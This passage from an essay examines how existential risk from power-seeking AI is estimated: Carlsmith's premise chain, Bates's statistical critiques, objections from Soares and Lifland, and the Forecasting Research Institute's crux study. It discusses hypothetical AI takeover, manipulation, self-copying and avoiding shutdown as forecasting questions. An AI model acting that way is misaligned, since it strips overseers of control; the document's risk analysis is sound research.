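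This estimate is a geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n numbers), which a few very small numbers can greatly reduce. In the two-premise example, the geometric mean of the four risks is 9%, or 12.5% if calculated from their odds, while the chance of catastrophe is 25%. Bates's own results are hard to reconcile with a 1.6% chance of catastrophe. About 5% of the artificial forecasts put the risk at 50% or more. If the forecasts describe worlds that people might be living in, as Bates suggested, the high-risk worlds alone contribute at least 5% × 50% = 2.5% to the overall chance. Bates acknowledged that a simple average of the forecasts would be much higher than the headline figure, perhaps around 15%.

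The ordinary mean gives the probability of a catastrophe across a set of possible worlds. Geometric means are useful for combining several people's forecasts of the same event, but the artificial forecasts combine answers that perhaps nobody held at the same time.

Bates had taken the method from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), in which Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord considered why humans have found no sign of alien civilisations when common estimates imply that there should be many. If a coin toss decided whether the galaxy would contain ten million other civilisations or none, the average would be five million, but there would be a 50% chance that humans were alone. Someone who used only the average would be baffled to find no sign of other civilisations.

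Martin, Chrisman and Englander explained why the method works for aliens but not for AI risk. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord wanted to know the chance that the number of alien civilizations is below one, which depends on how much of the distribution lies at the bottom. Modelling the uncertainty properly increases that share. In Carlsmith's model, each calculation already gives the probability of catastrophe. The chance that this probability is below 3% is a different quantity, which can be high even when catastrophe is fairly likely. In the two-premise example, there is a 75% chance that the risk is 9% or lower, yet catastrophe happens in a quarter of the possible futures.

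Bates cared more about the distribution than about the 1.6%, and that part of the argument still holds. Someone who puts both premises at 50% and someone who wavers between 10% and 90% for each both arrive at a 25% risk, but they should value research differently. If a study showed which value was right for the first premise, the second person's estimate would move to 5% or 45%. Bates recommended spending much more on finding out whether the risk is high or low, because the right precautions are different in each case.

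Bates also chose the question about containment, which corresponds to Carlsmith's Disempowerment premise, as the one that would reveal most about whether the risk is high or low. The self-described experts gave an average of 76% for it, compared with 57% for all respondents. Bates said this question appeared to account for almost all of the difference between the two groups' overall results. On the logarithmic measure used above for the reviewers and superforecasters, it accounts for about 62% of the difference. This is some further evidence that people disagree most about whether humans could regain control, although the respondents chose to take part and many others in the survey also thought alignment would be hard.

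### When the premises move together

The mean stays the same only if the uncertainties are independent. For any two uncertain quantities x and y,

E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y)

where E stands for the mean and cov for the covariance, which is positive when x and y tend to be high together. Martin, Chrisman and Englander treated the six premises as independent, which makes the covariances zero, but said that the real ones probably are not.

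Suppose both premises in the example depend on how hard it is to tell what an AI system is aiming for, so that they are equally likely to be both 10% or both 90%. The chance of catastrophe is then 1% or 81%, with a mean of 41%. That is 16 percentage points above the 25% given by multiplying the premises' averages, and the difference is their covariance. If one premise were always 10% when the other was 90%, the chance would be 9% every time. Uncertainty about the premises can therefore change the probability of catastrophe, and it raises that probability when pessimistic possibilities go together.

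A careful forecaster can get the same 41% by multiplying two single estimates, 50% for the first premise and 82% for the second. The second estimate is 82% because, if the first premise turns out to be true, the pessimistic case becomes nine times as likely as the optimistic one, and 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10% = 82%. Conditional probabilities require this adjustment, and a model that draws each premise separately can miss it. Bates called the random-draw method "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". For example, if the first AGI were a software copy of a human brain, that might change both its arrival date and the difficulty of aligning it. Bates thought the problem could be solved, but only by a better statistician.

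Drawing the reviewers' answers to each question independently halves their average risk estimate. Multiplying the probabilities within each of the nine complete sets of answers gives an average of 11.2%. Averaging the answers to each question first and then multiplying gives 5.6%, which is the mean that independent draws would give. The estimate falls because the draws separate answers that came from the same person. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave high probabilities for all six premises, but a random draw seldom combines six high answers. This is also why the fitted curve has so few high estimates.

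Martin, Chrisman and Englander wrote that a decision-maker can reduce meta-uncertainty to one number by taking the mean. For an official who trusts the nine reviewers equally, that number is about 11%, higher than both medians the team reported, 9.15% and 1%. But Kokotajlo's and Lifland's estimates account for 73% of that mean, and the other seven average less than 4%. The mean is the right number for the decision, but here it depends mostly on whether Open Philanthropy happened to invite those two.

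## Objections to the structure rather than the numbers

Every mean and median in the MTAIR team's version of Carlsmith's model comes from people who gave probabilities for his premises. Some reviewers did not give one for every premise, and others did but thought the premises were the wrong ones or too vague to estimate. Users can't record that kind of objection with the model's six sliders.

### Blanks in the spreadsheet

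Wallace, Soares and the second anonymous reviewer each left at least one premise blank. The anonymous reviewer also complained that the framing omitted correlations between disasters caused by misaligned AI and those caused by people misusing AI.

Any calculation that needs six estimates from each person has to leave out these three, who include the most pessimistic reviewer and one of the two most optimistic. The shares of the spread calculated earlier therefore describe only the nine people who were willing to use the whole chain.

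Even some of those nine wanted a different chain, but they disagreed about what was wrong with it. The first anonymous reviewer asked for a simpler argument with less detail. Garfinkel would have dropped High-impact failures and gone straight to Disempowerment. Nanda wanted an extra variable for warning shots.

The chain also omits disasters that could happen even if one of its premises is false. Carlsmith named some in his replies to Soares. Someone might accidentally deploy a dangerous system that did not look attractive to deploy, or build one out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive. People might also get alignment wrong even if it is easy. A reviewer who considers such cases likely can give accurate figures for all six premises and still get a product below their real estimate of the danger.

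### What survival requires

Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on aligning advanced AI, set out his objections in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021). He worked from a shorter version of the argument that Carlsmith had put in an appendix. This version keeps Timelines and Alignment difficulty, leaves out Incentives, and combines the last three premises into one.

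Carlsmith put the product of these three premises at about 5%, the same as for his original six. Soares gave them 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Soares took the size of this gap as a sign that they disagreed substantially about AI itself. The number of premises cannot explain the gap, because both used the same three.

Soares objected that Carlsmith had broken down only catastrophe into a chain of premises. He thought that survival also needs several things to go right. A chain for catastrophe alone makes it look as if several things must go wrong for catastrophe to happen, and any one of them going right is enough for survival. He suggested writing out a chain for each outcome and then trying to reconcile the two.

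Soares thought people face a harder task than a hostile AI system does. People need to use some AI system to prevent every other system from destroying the world, then hand control to a process that can be trusted with the future. A system that cares nothing for humanity has many cruder options. Soares also thought partial success might be worth little. Carlsmith pointed out that technologies often improve by degrees, as early aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet and later ones crossed the Atlantic. Soares replied that getting 90% of the way to a protein factory, a step towards technology that could end the danger, would let people do many impressive things but would not "90%-save the world".

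Soares gave an example in which humanity survives to 2070 only if three conditions all hold. Carlsmith found the example helpful but doubted that all three were necessary. He wrote that people might survive even if advanced AI arrived within 20 years, and that a research community that was not especially competent might still solve a fairly easy version of the alignment problem. He thought the conclusion would depend mainly on how sure someone was that survival requires all three conditions.

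The overall risk can depend heavily on whether survival requires every condition to hold. In an invented example, three independent conditions each have a 50% chance of holding. All three then hold in 12.5% of cases, so the risk is 87.5% if survival requires them all. Someone who gives that requirement a 30% chance of being real, and otherwise puts the risk at 5%, has an overall risk of about 30%. Raising the 30% to 60% raises the overall risk to about 55%, even though each condition is as likely to hold as before. Carlsmith was not sure what a probability for the requirement would mean, since he already gave some probability to surviving without all three conditions. One reading he suggested was the chance that he would come to accept the claim after thinking about it for longer.

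Lifland made a similar objection with an analogy to board games. Good players often aim for a "win condition", a position from which they are confident of winning, and he thought people should plan for AI in the same way. In his final position, aligned systems are in place and there is almost no chance that anyone will create a misaligned one that ruins things. In a possible intermediate position, the main developers have agreed to slow down, less capable AI systems watch for dangerous ones, and alignment research is moving quickly. Carlsmith's premises describe how a catastrophe would unfold, so a reader can estimate them without saying which safe position people would reach, or how.

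Lifland thought this lowered people's estimates in two ways. First, readers tend to ask whether a particular system, or set of systems, would take over, when the question is whether anyone will deploy one that does. If 20 developers each had an independent 5% chance of deploying such a system, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. (These figures are also invented, and the chance would be lower if the developers tended to fail together.) Second, a number like 64% or 95% feels overconfident, even when having many developers justifies it.

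Carlsmith replied that a model of how people reach a near-ideal outcome would have to cover far more than power-seeking AI, including the misuse of aligned systems, disappointing futures with no obvious disaster, and risks unrelated to AI. He accepted that his report could have said more about the need to reach a state in which nobody deploys a system that disempowers humanity. Lifland agreed that unrelated risks were out of scope, but still wanted to know which states would be stable enough to prevent the obvious catastrophes.

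A more general answer to both critics is that societies often get past a danger by correcting mistakes as they go, without first reaching a position anyone would call safe. Carlsmith's reply to Soares allows for this, and Aschenbrenner's confidence in correction depends on it. For example, the world has avoided nuclear war for decades without making it impossible.

How well this answers Lifland depends on the time period. A constant 1% risk per year gives a cumulative risk of about 36% over 45 years and 87% over 200. People could therefore have fairly good odds of muddling through to 2070 and still need Lifland's stable position in the longer run. Carlsmith asked only about the period to 2070, and muddling through is a stronger reply to that question than to one about the whole future.

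### The multi-stage fallacy

Critics often describe long chains of premises as examples of the "multi-stage fallacy". They argue that someone can make almost any claim look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages, asking for a reasonable-sounding probability at each, and multiplying. Soares compared an argument style that drives every answer to 12.5% with one that drives every answer to 1.5%. Three answers of 50% multiply to 12.5%, and six multiply to about 1.5%.

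Reluctance to give extreme probabilities is one source of error. If someone thinks each of six premises is 98% likely, the product is 89%. If they round each figure down to 90% to avoid sounding dogmatic, the product falls to 53%. A reader of Carlsmith's post about the reviews noted that giving a premise 100% is no more controversial than leaving it out. Anyone can add premises, such as that the universe will not suddenly decay into a different state, and giving ten of them 99% each lowers the answer by about a tenth.

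The same reluctance can push an estimate up. Someone who believes a premise has a 1% chance but writes 5% makes the product five times too high. Whether the bias runs up or down therefore depends on whether the person's real probabilities are mostly near 100% or include one near zero. Carlsmith was also concerned that people think it virtuous to be sceptical and so give low probabilities to any claim they are asked to assess. He had written a version of his argument with the premises framed positively to counteract this.

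The other source of error is failing to take the earlier premises as given when estimating the later ones. Soares argued that if the first one or two stages someone predicted do occur, the reasoning behind the prediction was probably at least partly right, and the later stages deserve more confidence. Carlsmith agreed, and looked for facts that might make several premises true together. His candidates were a fast or concentrated takeoff, general incompetence in society's response, and the possibility that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's pessimistic co-founder, is broadly right about AI. But he saw little connection between how hard alignment is and when APS systems arrive.

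He sketched a replacement argument with two steps: whether artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070, and whether the people at MIRI who then expect catastrophe are right. This avoids multiplying a long series of probabilities, but it would be useless for finding cruxes because it replaces the disputes about alignment, incentives and recovery with a single judgement about whom to trust.

Carlsmith's main defence was that some claims require several things to be true. For example, winning the lottery and being struck by lightning on the same day is unlikely however you word it. In a reply to a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he accepted that there were questions about multi-stage fallacies but warned that not splitting a claim into steps can hide how many conditions it has. He considered the three-premise version close to the minimum, since AI has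 to arrive, alignment has to be a real problem, and people have to fail to solve it.

Good Judgment asked its superforecasters about the fallacy directly in a survey. It described both sources of error, then asked whether the product of a forecaster's six figures differed much from the probability they would have given in a single overall estimate, and in which direction. The question invited a written answer, but the first-round figures also allow a rough check. The median overall estimate was about twice the median of the individual products, which is the direction the critics predict, and the difference was far larger for two of the AI experts.

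Among the reviewers, Kokotajlo's overall estimate and the answer Garfinkel had expected were also higher than the products of their probabilities for each step. Garfinkel thought the long chain might have biased his estimate downwards even if the argument does have that structure, and Carlsmith said he was sympathetic to that possibility too.

This is reasonable evidence that multiplying gives lower answers than estimating directly, but it does not show which answer is better. A direct estimate may be too high because the forecaster has pictured one vivid route to disaster and forgotten how many things must happen for it to occur. A forecaster who gives both answers in the same sitting can also adjust one to match the other, which would hide part of the difference.

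### Premises that cover several situations

Martin tried the MTAIR team's version of the model in 2023 at a workshop with fellows of PIBBSS, a programme that brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety. He reported that much of the discussion was about what the premises meant. Participants had particular trouble with the premise "Alignment difficulty", because very different situations can follow if it is true.

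They took the premise to mean that at least one APS system is misaligned, and that any given deployed system has a reasonable chance of being misaligned. A careful developer might still have a well-behaved system that helps with defence while a reckless competitor has a dangerous one. Warnings might have led to a strong response without help from any APS system. A misaligned system might appear without warning and improve too quickly for anyone to react. Or progress might be slow and every system misaligned. To estimate High-impact failures, a forecaster has to judge how likely each situation is, estimate the risk in each, and add up the results.

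The table gives invented figures for these four situations.

| Situation, given the first three premises | Share of cases | Chance of high-impact failures | Chance of disempowerment, given such failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned systems help with defence | 40% | 20% | 5% |
| Warnings lead to a strong response | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| A misaligned system improves too quickly to stop | 10% | 100% | 95% |
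| Slow progress, but every system is misaligned | 20% | 80% | 60% |

The overall chance of high-impact failures is 8% + 9% + 10% + 16% = 43%. A forecaster who uses the original shares to average the last column gets 26.5% for Disempowerment. The correct figure is 47%, because the two worst situations make up 30% of all cases but 60% of those with high-impact failures. The conditioning error that Soares described therefore reduces the final answer by almost half, and the user would see no sign of it on the model's page of sliders.

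The trillion-dollar damage threshold caused more difficulty. Participants discussed some takeovers that would involve little damage beforehand. People might give more and more authority to a system that seems aligned, letting it gain resources legitimately, or a system might gain control quietly through manipulation and economic pressure. Someone who expects a quiet takeover has to give High-impact failures a low probability, which lowers a total they already consider too low. Participants also asked whether money spent on defences should count towards the trillion.

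Two years earlier, Garfinkel had similar difficulty picturing a trillion-dollar disaster. A financial crash, a pandemic and a policy that slowed growth would require very different degrees of misalignment. Carlsmith agreed that the premise was ambiguous and added his own case, in which AI systems build a separate economy and expand into space without doing any damage. Reviewers and workshop participants ran into the problem separately, so the fault probably lies in the premise. The ambiguity also weakens the finding that the superforecasters disagreed with Carlsmith after the trillion-dollar point, because they may not all have had the same kind of event in mind.

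Several participants in Martin's workshop wanted to split Alignment difficulty into two premises, one for how likely people are to build misaligned APS systems and one for how hard it is to build aligned ones. They thought the model should also include whether developers can detect misalignment, since that affects which systems they deploy. They wanted to replace "advanced capability" with more measurable skills, such as hacking, economic manipulation and spreading propaganda. The order in which AI systems acquire abilities could also matter. If systems understand their strategic situation before they can plan well, people may catch clumsy attempts at manipulation and treat them as warnings.

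These requests conflict with Soares's objection to long chains, because splitting a premise makes it easier to estimate but adds a stage. The participants agreed with Soares that Carlsmith's model leans towards optimism, but thought it would be a mistake to replace it, as he proposed, with one that leans equally far the other way. They also noted that rapid technological or social change could lead to catastrophe without any system seeking power, which neither version covers.

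Definitions also affected Timelines. Most published forecasts concern artificial general intelligence or "transformative" AI, which some writers define by its effect on the economy, while Carlsmith's premise concerns APS systems. Researchers disagree about which will come first. The participants thought forecasters would probably start from the published figures and adjust them too little. One reader replied to Martin that APS, though vague, is still the better concept because a system can be dangerous without matching every human ability.

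The incentives premise, on which most reviewers had seemed to agree, is also unclear. In a later online discussion, a critic cited Carlsmith's 80% as the chance that "anyone would even try to build agentic AI", and called the report an example of the multi-stage fallacy. Another participant answered that the premise is about strong incentives to build APS systems specifically, and put it at 90% or a little more. A third offered to bet against such a low figure and proposed annual spending of $1 billion as the test. The second participant had meant much larger incentives, at the time when APS systems become feasible. That estimate also allowed for the chance that some other kind of AI might be more competitive by then. The participants needed to agree on what counted as a strong incentive before they could tell from their figures whether they disagreed about AI.

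### What counts as disempowerment

"Permanent disempowerment", the vaguest term in Carlsmith's report, appears in the premise that contributes most to the gap between his estimate and the superforecasters'. Garfinkel wrote that clarifying the term would be the most valuable improvement to the report, because it is the central thing the report tries to predict. He found it hard to assign a probability to the report's main hypothesis, partly because he could not picture what a world where humans were permanently disempowered would be like, how misaligned systems would exercise power in it, or how it would come about.

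Humanity has clearly been disempowered if AI systems kill everyone, or imprison people under a government that ignores them. Garfinkel tested the concept on a harder case, the world in Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, where software copies of human brains come to dominate the economy. He saw reasons both for and against saying that humanity had been disempowered there. Carlsmith thought the answer depended on whether the copies count as human and on how far people had intended the change. He called it an edge case if the copies gained power through voluntary trade that most people would have rejected on reflection.

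Garfinkel also asked whether disempowerment has to happen at once, or whether different systems might each remove a little human control, year after year, until none was left. Carlsmith thought people would be more likely to notice and stop such a slow process. He gave most weight to two faster possibilities: a group of AI systems gaining a decisive advantage, or misaligned systems around the world gaining power in separate ways over perhaps less than five years.

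In another of Garfinkel's examples, a system behaves like a benign dictator that cares about people's welfare but will not let anyone switch it off. Carlsmith was inclined not to count this as disempowerment if people could still direct large resources as they wished. A reviewer who did count it would probably give a higher figure for Disempowerment and a lower one for Catastrophe, as Aschenbrenner said would happen if he included milder takeovers. The product might hardly change, but someone comparing reviewers premise by premise could mistake a difference in how they define disempowerment for a disagreement about how likely it is.

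The MTAIR team had expected this kind of trouble when it postponed collecting probabilities for its own map. Carlsmith's method exposed it through written exchanges with people who had already given their probabilities.

### A structural change with a measured effect

Most people who raised these objections did not estimate how much a better structure would change the result. Bates, who had argued in an earlier essay that uncertainty lowers the risk, did so in an entry to a later Open Philanthropy contest. He thought people who model AI risk spend much more effort refining probabilities than questioning structure, and he tried to show the problem with this by changing a single assumption.

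Carlsmith's chain assigns each premise a probability but does not model when anything happens. Bates compared this to watching one runner in a hurdles race and asking only whether that runner finishes, when he wanted to know who finishes first. Out-of-control AI cannot destroy civilisation if researchers solve alignment before a dangerous system causes a catastrophe, or if some other disaster destroys civilisation first.

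Comparing typical dates can hide the chance that alignment is solved before a catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe would come in either 2040 or 2060, with equal probability, and the solution to alignment in either 2050 or 2070. The average date is 2050 for the catastrophe and 2060 for the solution, but the solution still comes first in one of the four equally likely combinations, when it arrives in 2050 and the catastrophe would have come in 2060.

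Respondents to Bates's 2022 survey gave a median date for a catastrophe between 2054 and 2057, depending on how he asked, and a median date of 2060 for solving alignment. About a fifth of them still expected the solution to come first. Bates simulated which would come first thousands of times, drawing dates at random from the survey. He fixed the chance of passing each hurdle at its average so that only the new structure could change the result. The risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%.

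The fall overstates how much safer people would be, because some of the probability moved to other disasters, such as nuclear war. Bates also assumed that researchers solve alignment in a single step that removes the danger completely. He said this assumption was probably unrealistic and that someone who knows more about alignment should replace it. His model is more useful for questions about timing. When he moved the invention of advanced AI from 2024 to 2070, the risk roughly halved, an effect that Carlsmith's chain cannot represent.

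A reduction of about a third could matter to an official deciding how much to spend, but it is small compared with the disagreement among the reviewers. Bates's change divides the risk by about 1.5, while Kokotajlo's product is more than 100 times Garfinkel's. Even on Incentives, where the reviewers were closest, the highest figure was 1.8 times the lowest, excluding Thorstad. Moving from Garfinkel's estimate to Kokotajlo's would take about twelve changes as large as Bates's, all in the same direction.

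Other structural changes could have larger effects. Bates said he would be extremely surprised if an expert could not find one with twice the effect of his. Soares's proposed change, a chain of conditions for survival, might have a much larger effect, since the MTAIR team's work showed that such a chain can turn a low risk into a high one. But Soares did not give probabilities for the conditions in his example, which Bates regretted, so nobody can compare its effect with the 3.1 percentage points that Bates found.

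## A direct test of how much cruxes explain

Carlsmith and the MTAIR team hoped that finding the source of a disagreement would help people resolve it, but neither measured how much of a disagreement a single crux could explain. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to measure this by spending two months with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, looking for questions whose answers would change their estimates. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger et al., 2024) reported that learning the answer to the best question they found would, on average, close about 1 percentage point of the roughly 20-point gap between the two groups.

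### How the two groups worked

The institute already knew that discussion alone might not change forecasts much. In its 2022 tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that four months of discussion, with incentives to share good arguments, did not materially change either group's forecasts. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never heard the case for concern from people who could make it well, and the new project was partly a test of that suspicion.

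All 11 sceptics had taken part in the tournament, where they had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% and explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were specialists. To recruit the concerned group, the institute first took recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. It wanted people who would probably put the risk above 10% and who would work well with opponents.

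The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the concerned group spent 31. They argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each person had a call with someone from the other group. On these calls, they summarised each other's views and tried to think of cruxes.

They disagreed about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined this as extinction, or a collapse that keeps either the world's population below one million or its annual output below $1 trillion for at least a million years. Carlsmith's definition is much broader and can include disasters that kill no one.

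Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. To be useful, an idea had to become a yes-or-no question, usually one that could be answered by 2030. For example, a worry that AI might escape human control became the question of whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI models could make plans to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off "in the wild". METR, then called ARC Evals, is an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities.

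Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 such questions and about an hour on each of four that seemed especially promising. One of the four was about economic growth up to 2070.

### The METR question, worked through

For each question, participants gave the chance of a yes and the chance of catastrophe supposing that the answer was yes. The researchers already had everyone's overall estimate, so they could calculate the chance of catastrophe supposing that the answer was no. They used the rule that an overall estimate is the average of the two conditional ones, weighted by how likely each answer is:

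P(catastrophe) = P(yes) × P(catastrophe | yes) + P(no) × P(catastrophe | no)

Yael, a concerned participant (the names are aliases), put the overall risk at 22.9%, the chance of a yes on the METR question at 31.5%, and the risk after a yes at 30.5%. Yael's estimate of the risk after a no must therefore be (22.9% − 0.315 × 30.5%) / 0.685 = 19.4%. Of the 121 possible pairs of a concerned participant and a sceptic, Yael and a sceptic called Blake had the median narrowing of the gap on this question.

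| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk after a yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk after a no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |
| Chance of a yes | 15% | 31.5% | |

Rosenberg and colleagues combined the two probabilities of a yes into one, 22.2%, by taking the geometric mean of their odds. The expected gap is then 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points, about 1 point less than the current 22.7. The researchers gave 21.48 points, apparently by taking 5.35% off 22.7. That percentage is the reduction in disagreement on a logarithmic scale, which they chose because they thought a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%.

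The 1 point is an average of two opposite results. A yes would push Blake and Yael more than 7 points further apart, and a no would bring them 3.5 points closer together. Most of the convergence comes from Yael growing less worried if several more years pass without these abilities appearing.

The expected gap also depends on whose chance of a yes is right. If Yael's 31.5% is right, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, because consistent forecasters cannot expect their own estimates to change on average, and Blake's estimate hardly changes after either answer. If Blake's 15% is right, the expected gap is 20.9 points.

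Despite its small effect, the METR question was clearly the best the project found. For 49 of the 121 pairs, it would reduce disagreement more than any other question resolving by 2030, if its ten-minute and one-hour versions count as one question. The runner-up, about AI systems writing and deploying new AI software, came first for seven pairs.

### Questions that matter to one side

A crux for one group was often irrelevant to the other. The table gives each group's median answers to some of the questions. At the start, the median risk estimate was 25% in the concerned group and 0.1% among the sceptics.

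| Question, to be settled by 2030 | Concerned: chance of yes | Concerned: risk after a yes | Sceptics: chance of yes | Sceptics: risk after a yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the dangerous abilities | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers say they have halved their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster from the tournament puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
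| Experts chosen by the concerned group accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Two major powers declare war on each other and fight for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.1% |

The concerned group's median stays at 25% if the METR question resolves yes, because its members disagreed about what a yes would mean. Some thought it would show that dangerous AI was closer, while others thought it would show that the tests worked and had caught the problem in time.

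The most informative question for each group was whether people whose judgement it trusted would change their minds. For the concerned group, these people were alignment researchers, and for the sceptics, they were superforecasters. Rosenberg and colleagues thought the most likely explanation was that participants would take such a change as a sign of important new evidence, but they did not rule out that participants would simply be deferring. This type of crux is unsatisfying as an explanation of the disagreement, because it leaves open what would persuade the researchers or the superforecasters.

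Resolving a crux can also widen a disagreement. Riley, who was concerned, put the risk at 30%, and would lower it to 15% if the alignment researchers became less worried and raise it to 33.8% if they did not. Claire, a sceptic, put it at 0.0000001% and would keep it there in either case. Both thought the researchers would probably not change their minds, so the expected gap between them grows from 30 points to about 33.

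Several familiar topics had no value as cruxes for the median person in either group: whether US growth would reach 4%, whether the government would require testing before AI systems are deployed, and whether AI would become a partisan issue.

The possibility that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2070 mattered far more to the concerned group than to the sceptics. The concerned group's median probability for such growth was 43%, against 2% among the sceptics, and the two groups' ranges did not overlap. Ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four saw no effect. Those who expected lower risk argued that an economy can grow that fast only if people have learned to control powerful AI. In an influence diagram, the 18 participants who saw an effect would all draw the same arrow from growth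 to catastrophe but disagree about whether growth raises or lowers the risk.

### Closer over a thousand years

The groups came closer together when the institute asked about a longer period and a wider range of disasters caused by AI, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 on a 10-point scale.

| When the first such disaster happens | Concerned, median | Sceptics, median |
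|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

(The columns do not add up to 100% because each figure is a separate median.)

The concerned group put the chance of disaster over the thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. The concerned group expected almost all the danger in this century, while the sceptics spread it over the whole period. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% and 90%. But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics thought a long tail of important tasks would still need people, that robots would improve more slowly than software, and that societies might decide not to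 use powerful systems widely.

Including milder disasters brings the two groups' estimates closer as a ratio, while extending the period narrows the gap in percentage points. The concerned group's final estimate for existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the sceptics'. With milder disasters included, the ratio for the same period is under 5, so the broader definition accounts for most of the agreement in relative terms. But the gap before 2100 grows from 20 to 27 percentage points, and it falls to 10 only when later centuries are included. An official planning for the next few decades would therefore still get very different advice from the two groups.

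The concerned group gave a median probability of 32% that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the sceptics gave a median of 1%, so the two groups disagree about more than whether a few people would survive.

### What moved during the two months

By the end of the project, the concerned group's median had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error.

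Little of this movement seems to have come from the other side's arguments. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six concerned participants who moved said it was because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. A fifth had shifted some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that fell outside the institute's definition, and the sixth gave no reason.

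Beliefs often change little in this kind of work. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had worked with an opponent said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated. Some of those scholars had joint studies to learn from, whereas the AI participants mostly had each other's arguments and the news.

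Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that misunderstanding was unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreement. At the end, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists were similar. However, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned position left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that survival also needs many things to go right. Soares had made the same argument against Carlsmith's chain of premises, so the omission may matter more than a single missing item normally would.

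The researchers suspected that deeper differences in worldview contributed to the disagreement. The sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents after a more intelligent species arrived. Both are outside views, so part of the dispute is about which past cases resemble AI, and answering questions about 2030 would not settle that part. A difference in worldview would also fit Carlsmith's suspicion that people accept many of the same considerations but weigh them differently.

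One reader objected that the concerned group's greater trust in multi-step arguments reflects a different worldview only if the group also trusts such arguments on other subjects. Another suggested that predicting a break with the past takes a longer argument than predicting that things will go on as before. The project covered only AI, so its results can't settle which explanation is right. The researchers wondered how far explicit arguments determine anyone's beliefs on the subject.

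### How much depends on the design

With 11 people on each side, Rosenberg and colleagues could rank only a few of the questions with any confidence. Pairs also varied a lot around the median. The METR question made no difference to many pairs and would push a few further apart.

The 2030 deadline probably matters more. It allowed a check within a few years, but participants were forecasting events up to 2100, and many sceptics expected the danger to come even later. Developments in the 2040s might separate the two views much better, though they can't settle the argument today.

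The way the institute chose participants also limits how much any question could reduce their disagreement. The researchers pointed out that people who still disagree strongly probably have no single question that would bring them together, because otherwise they would already disagree less. Sceptics with very low estimates can also expect little change in them. Someone at 0.1% cannot consistently see more than a 10% chance of later moving to 1%, because a 10% chance of reaching 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%.

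Participants considered each question separately, not in combination. Several answers together might close much more of the gap than one, but their effects cannot simply be added up, because if METR finds the dangerous abilities, AI is also more likely to write and deploy its own successors.

The wording of the questions was also a problem. Both groups thought it mattered whether AI systems tend to seek power and resources whatever their goals, yet a question about four published demonstrations of this had no value for the median person in either group. One participant said that such demonstrations would be easy to produce. On the METR question, another said the forecast varied "massively" with what would count as resisting shutdown. People may also imagine different events when they suppose the answer is yes. Someone who expects dangerous AI may picture a system that defies a government,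 while a sceptic may picture one that barely meets the criteria in a test.

Most of these limits suggest that better cruxes than the METR question could exist. Still, 22 people and a team of researchers spent two months looking for them, with far more support than most people who argue about AI have. Anyone who claims that one near-term question would settle the debate would need to show that it explains more of the disagreement than the METR question did.

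The researchers expected most of the questions to resolve in 2030. The METR question could resolve yes earlier, but it cannot resolve no until that year is over. Either answer would test only part of the method, because people making a conditional forecast are also predicting their own reaction. Yael expects to move to 30.5% after a yes, and someone would have to ask Yael again to find out whether that happened. The Forecasting Research Institute has continued to ask conditional questions. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a survey in which forecasters estimated many of the risks under different scenarios for AI progress.

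### Sorting the disagreements in public arguments

The collaboration depended on people willing to spend weeks with their opponents, but in *Why They Disagree*, Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong analysed arguments that people had already made in public. They used everything guests said about the risks and effects of AI in the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, from 2018 to March 2026.

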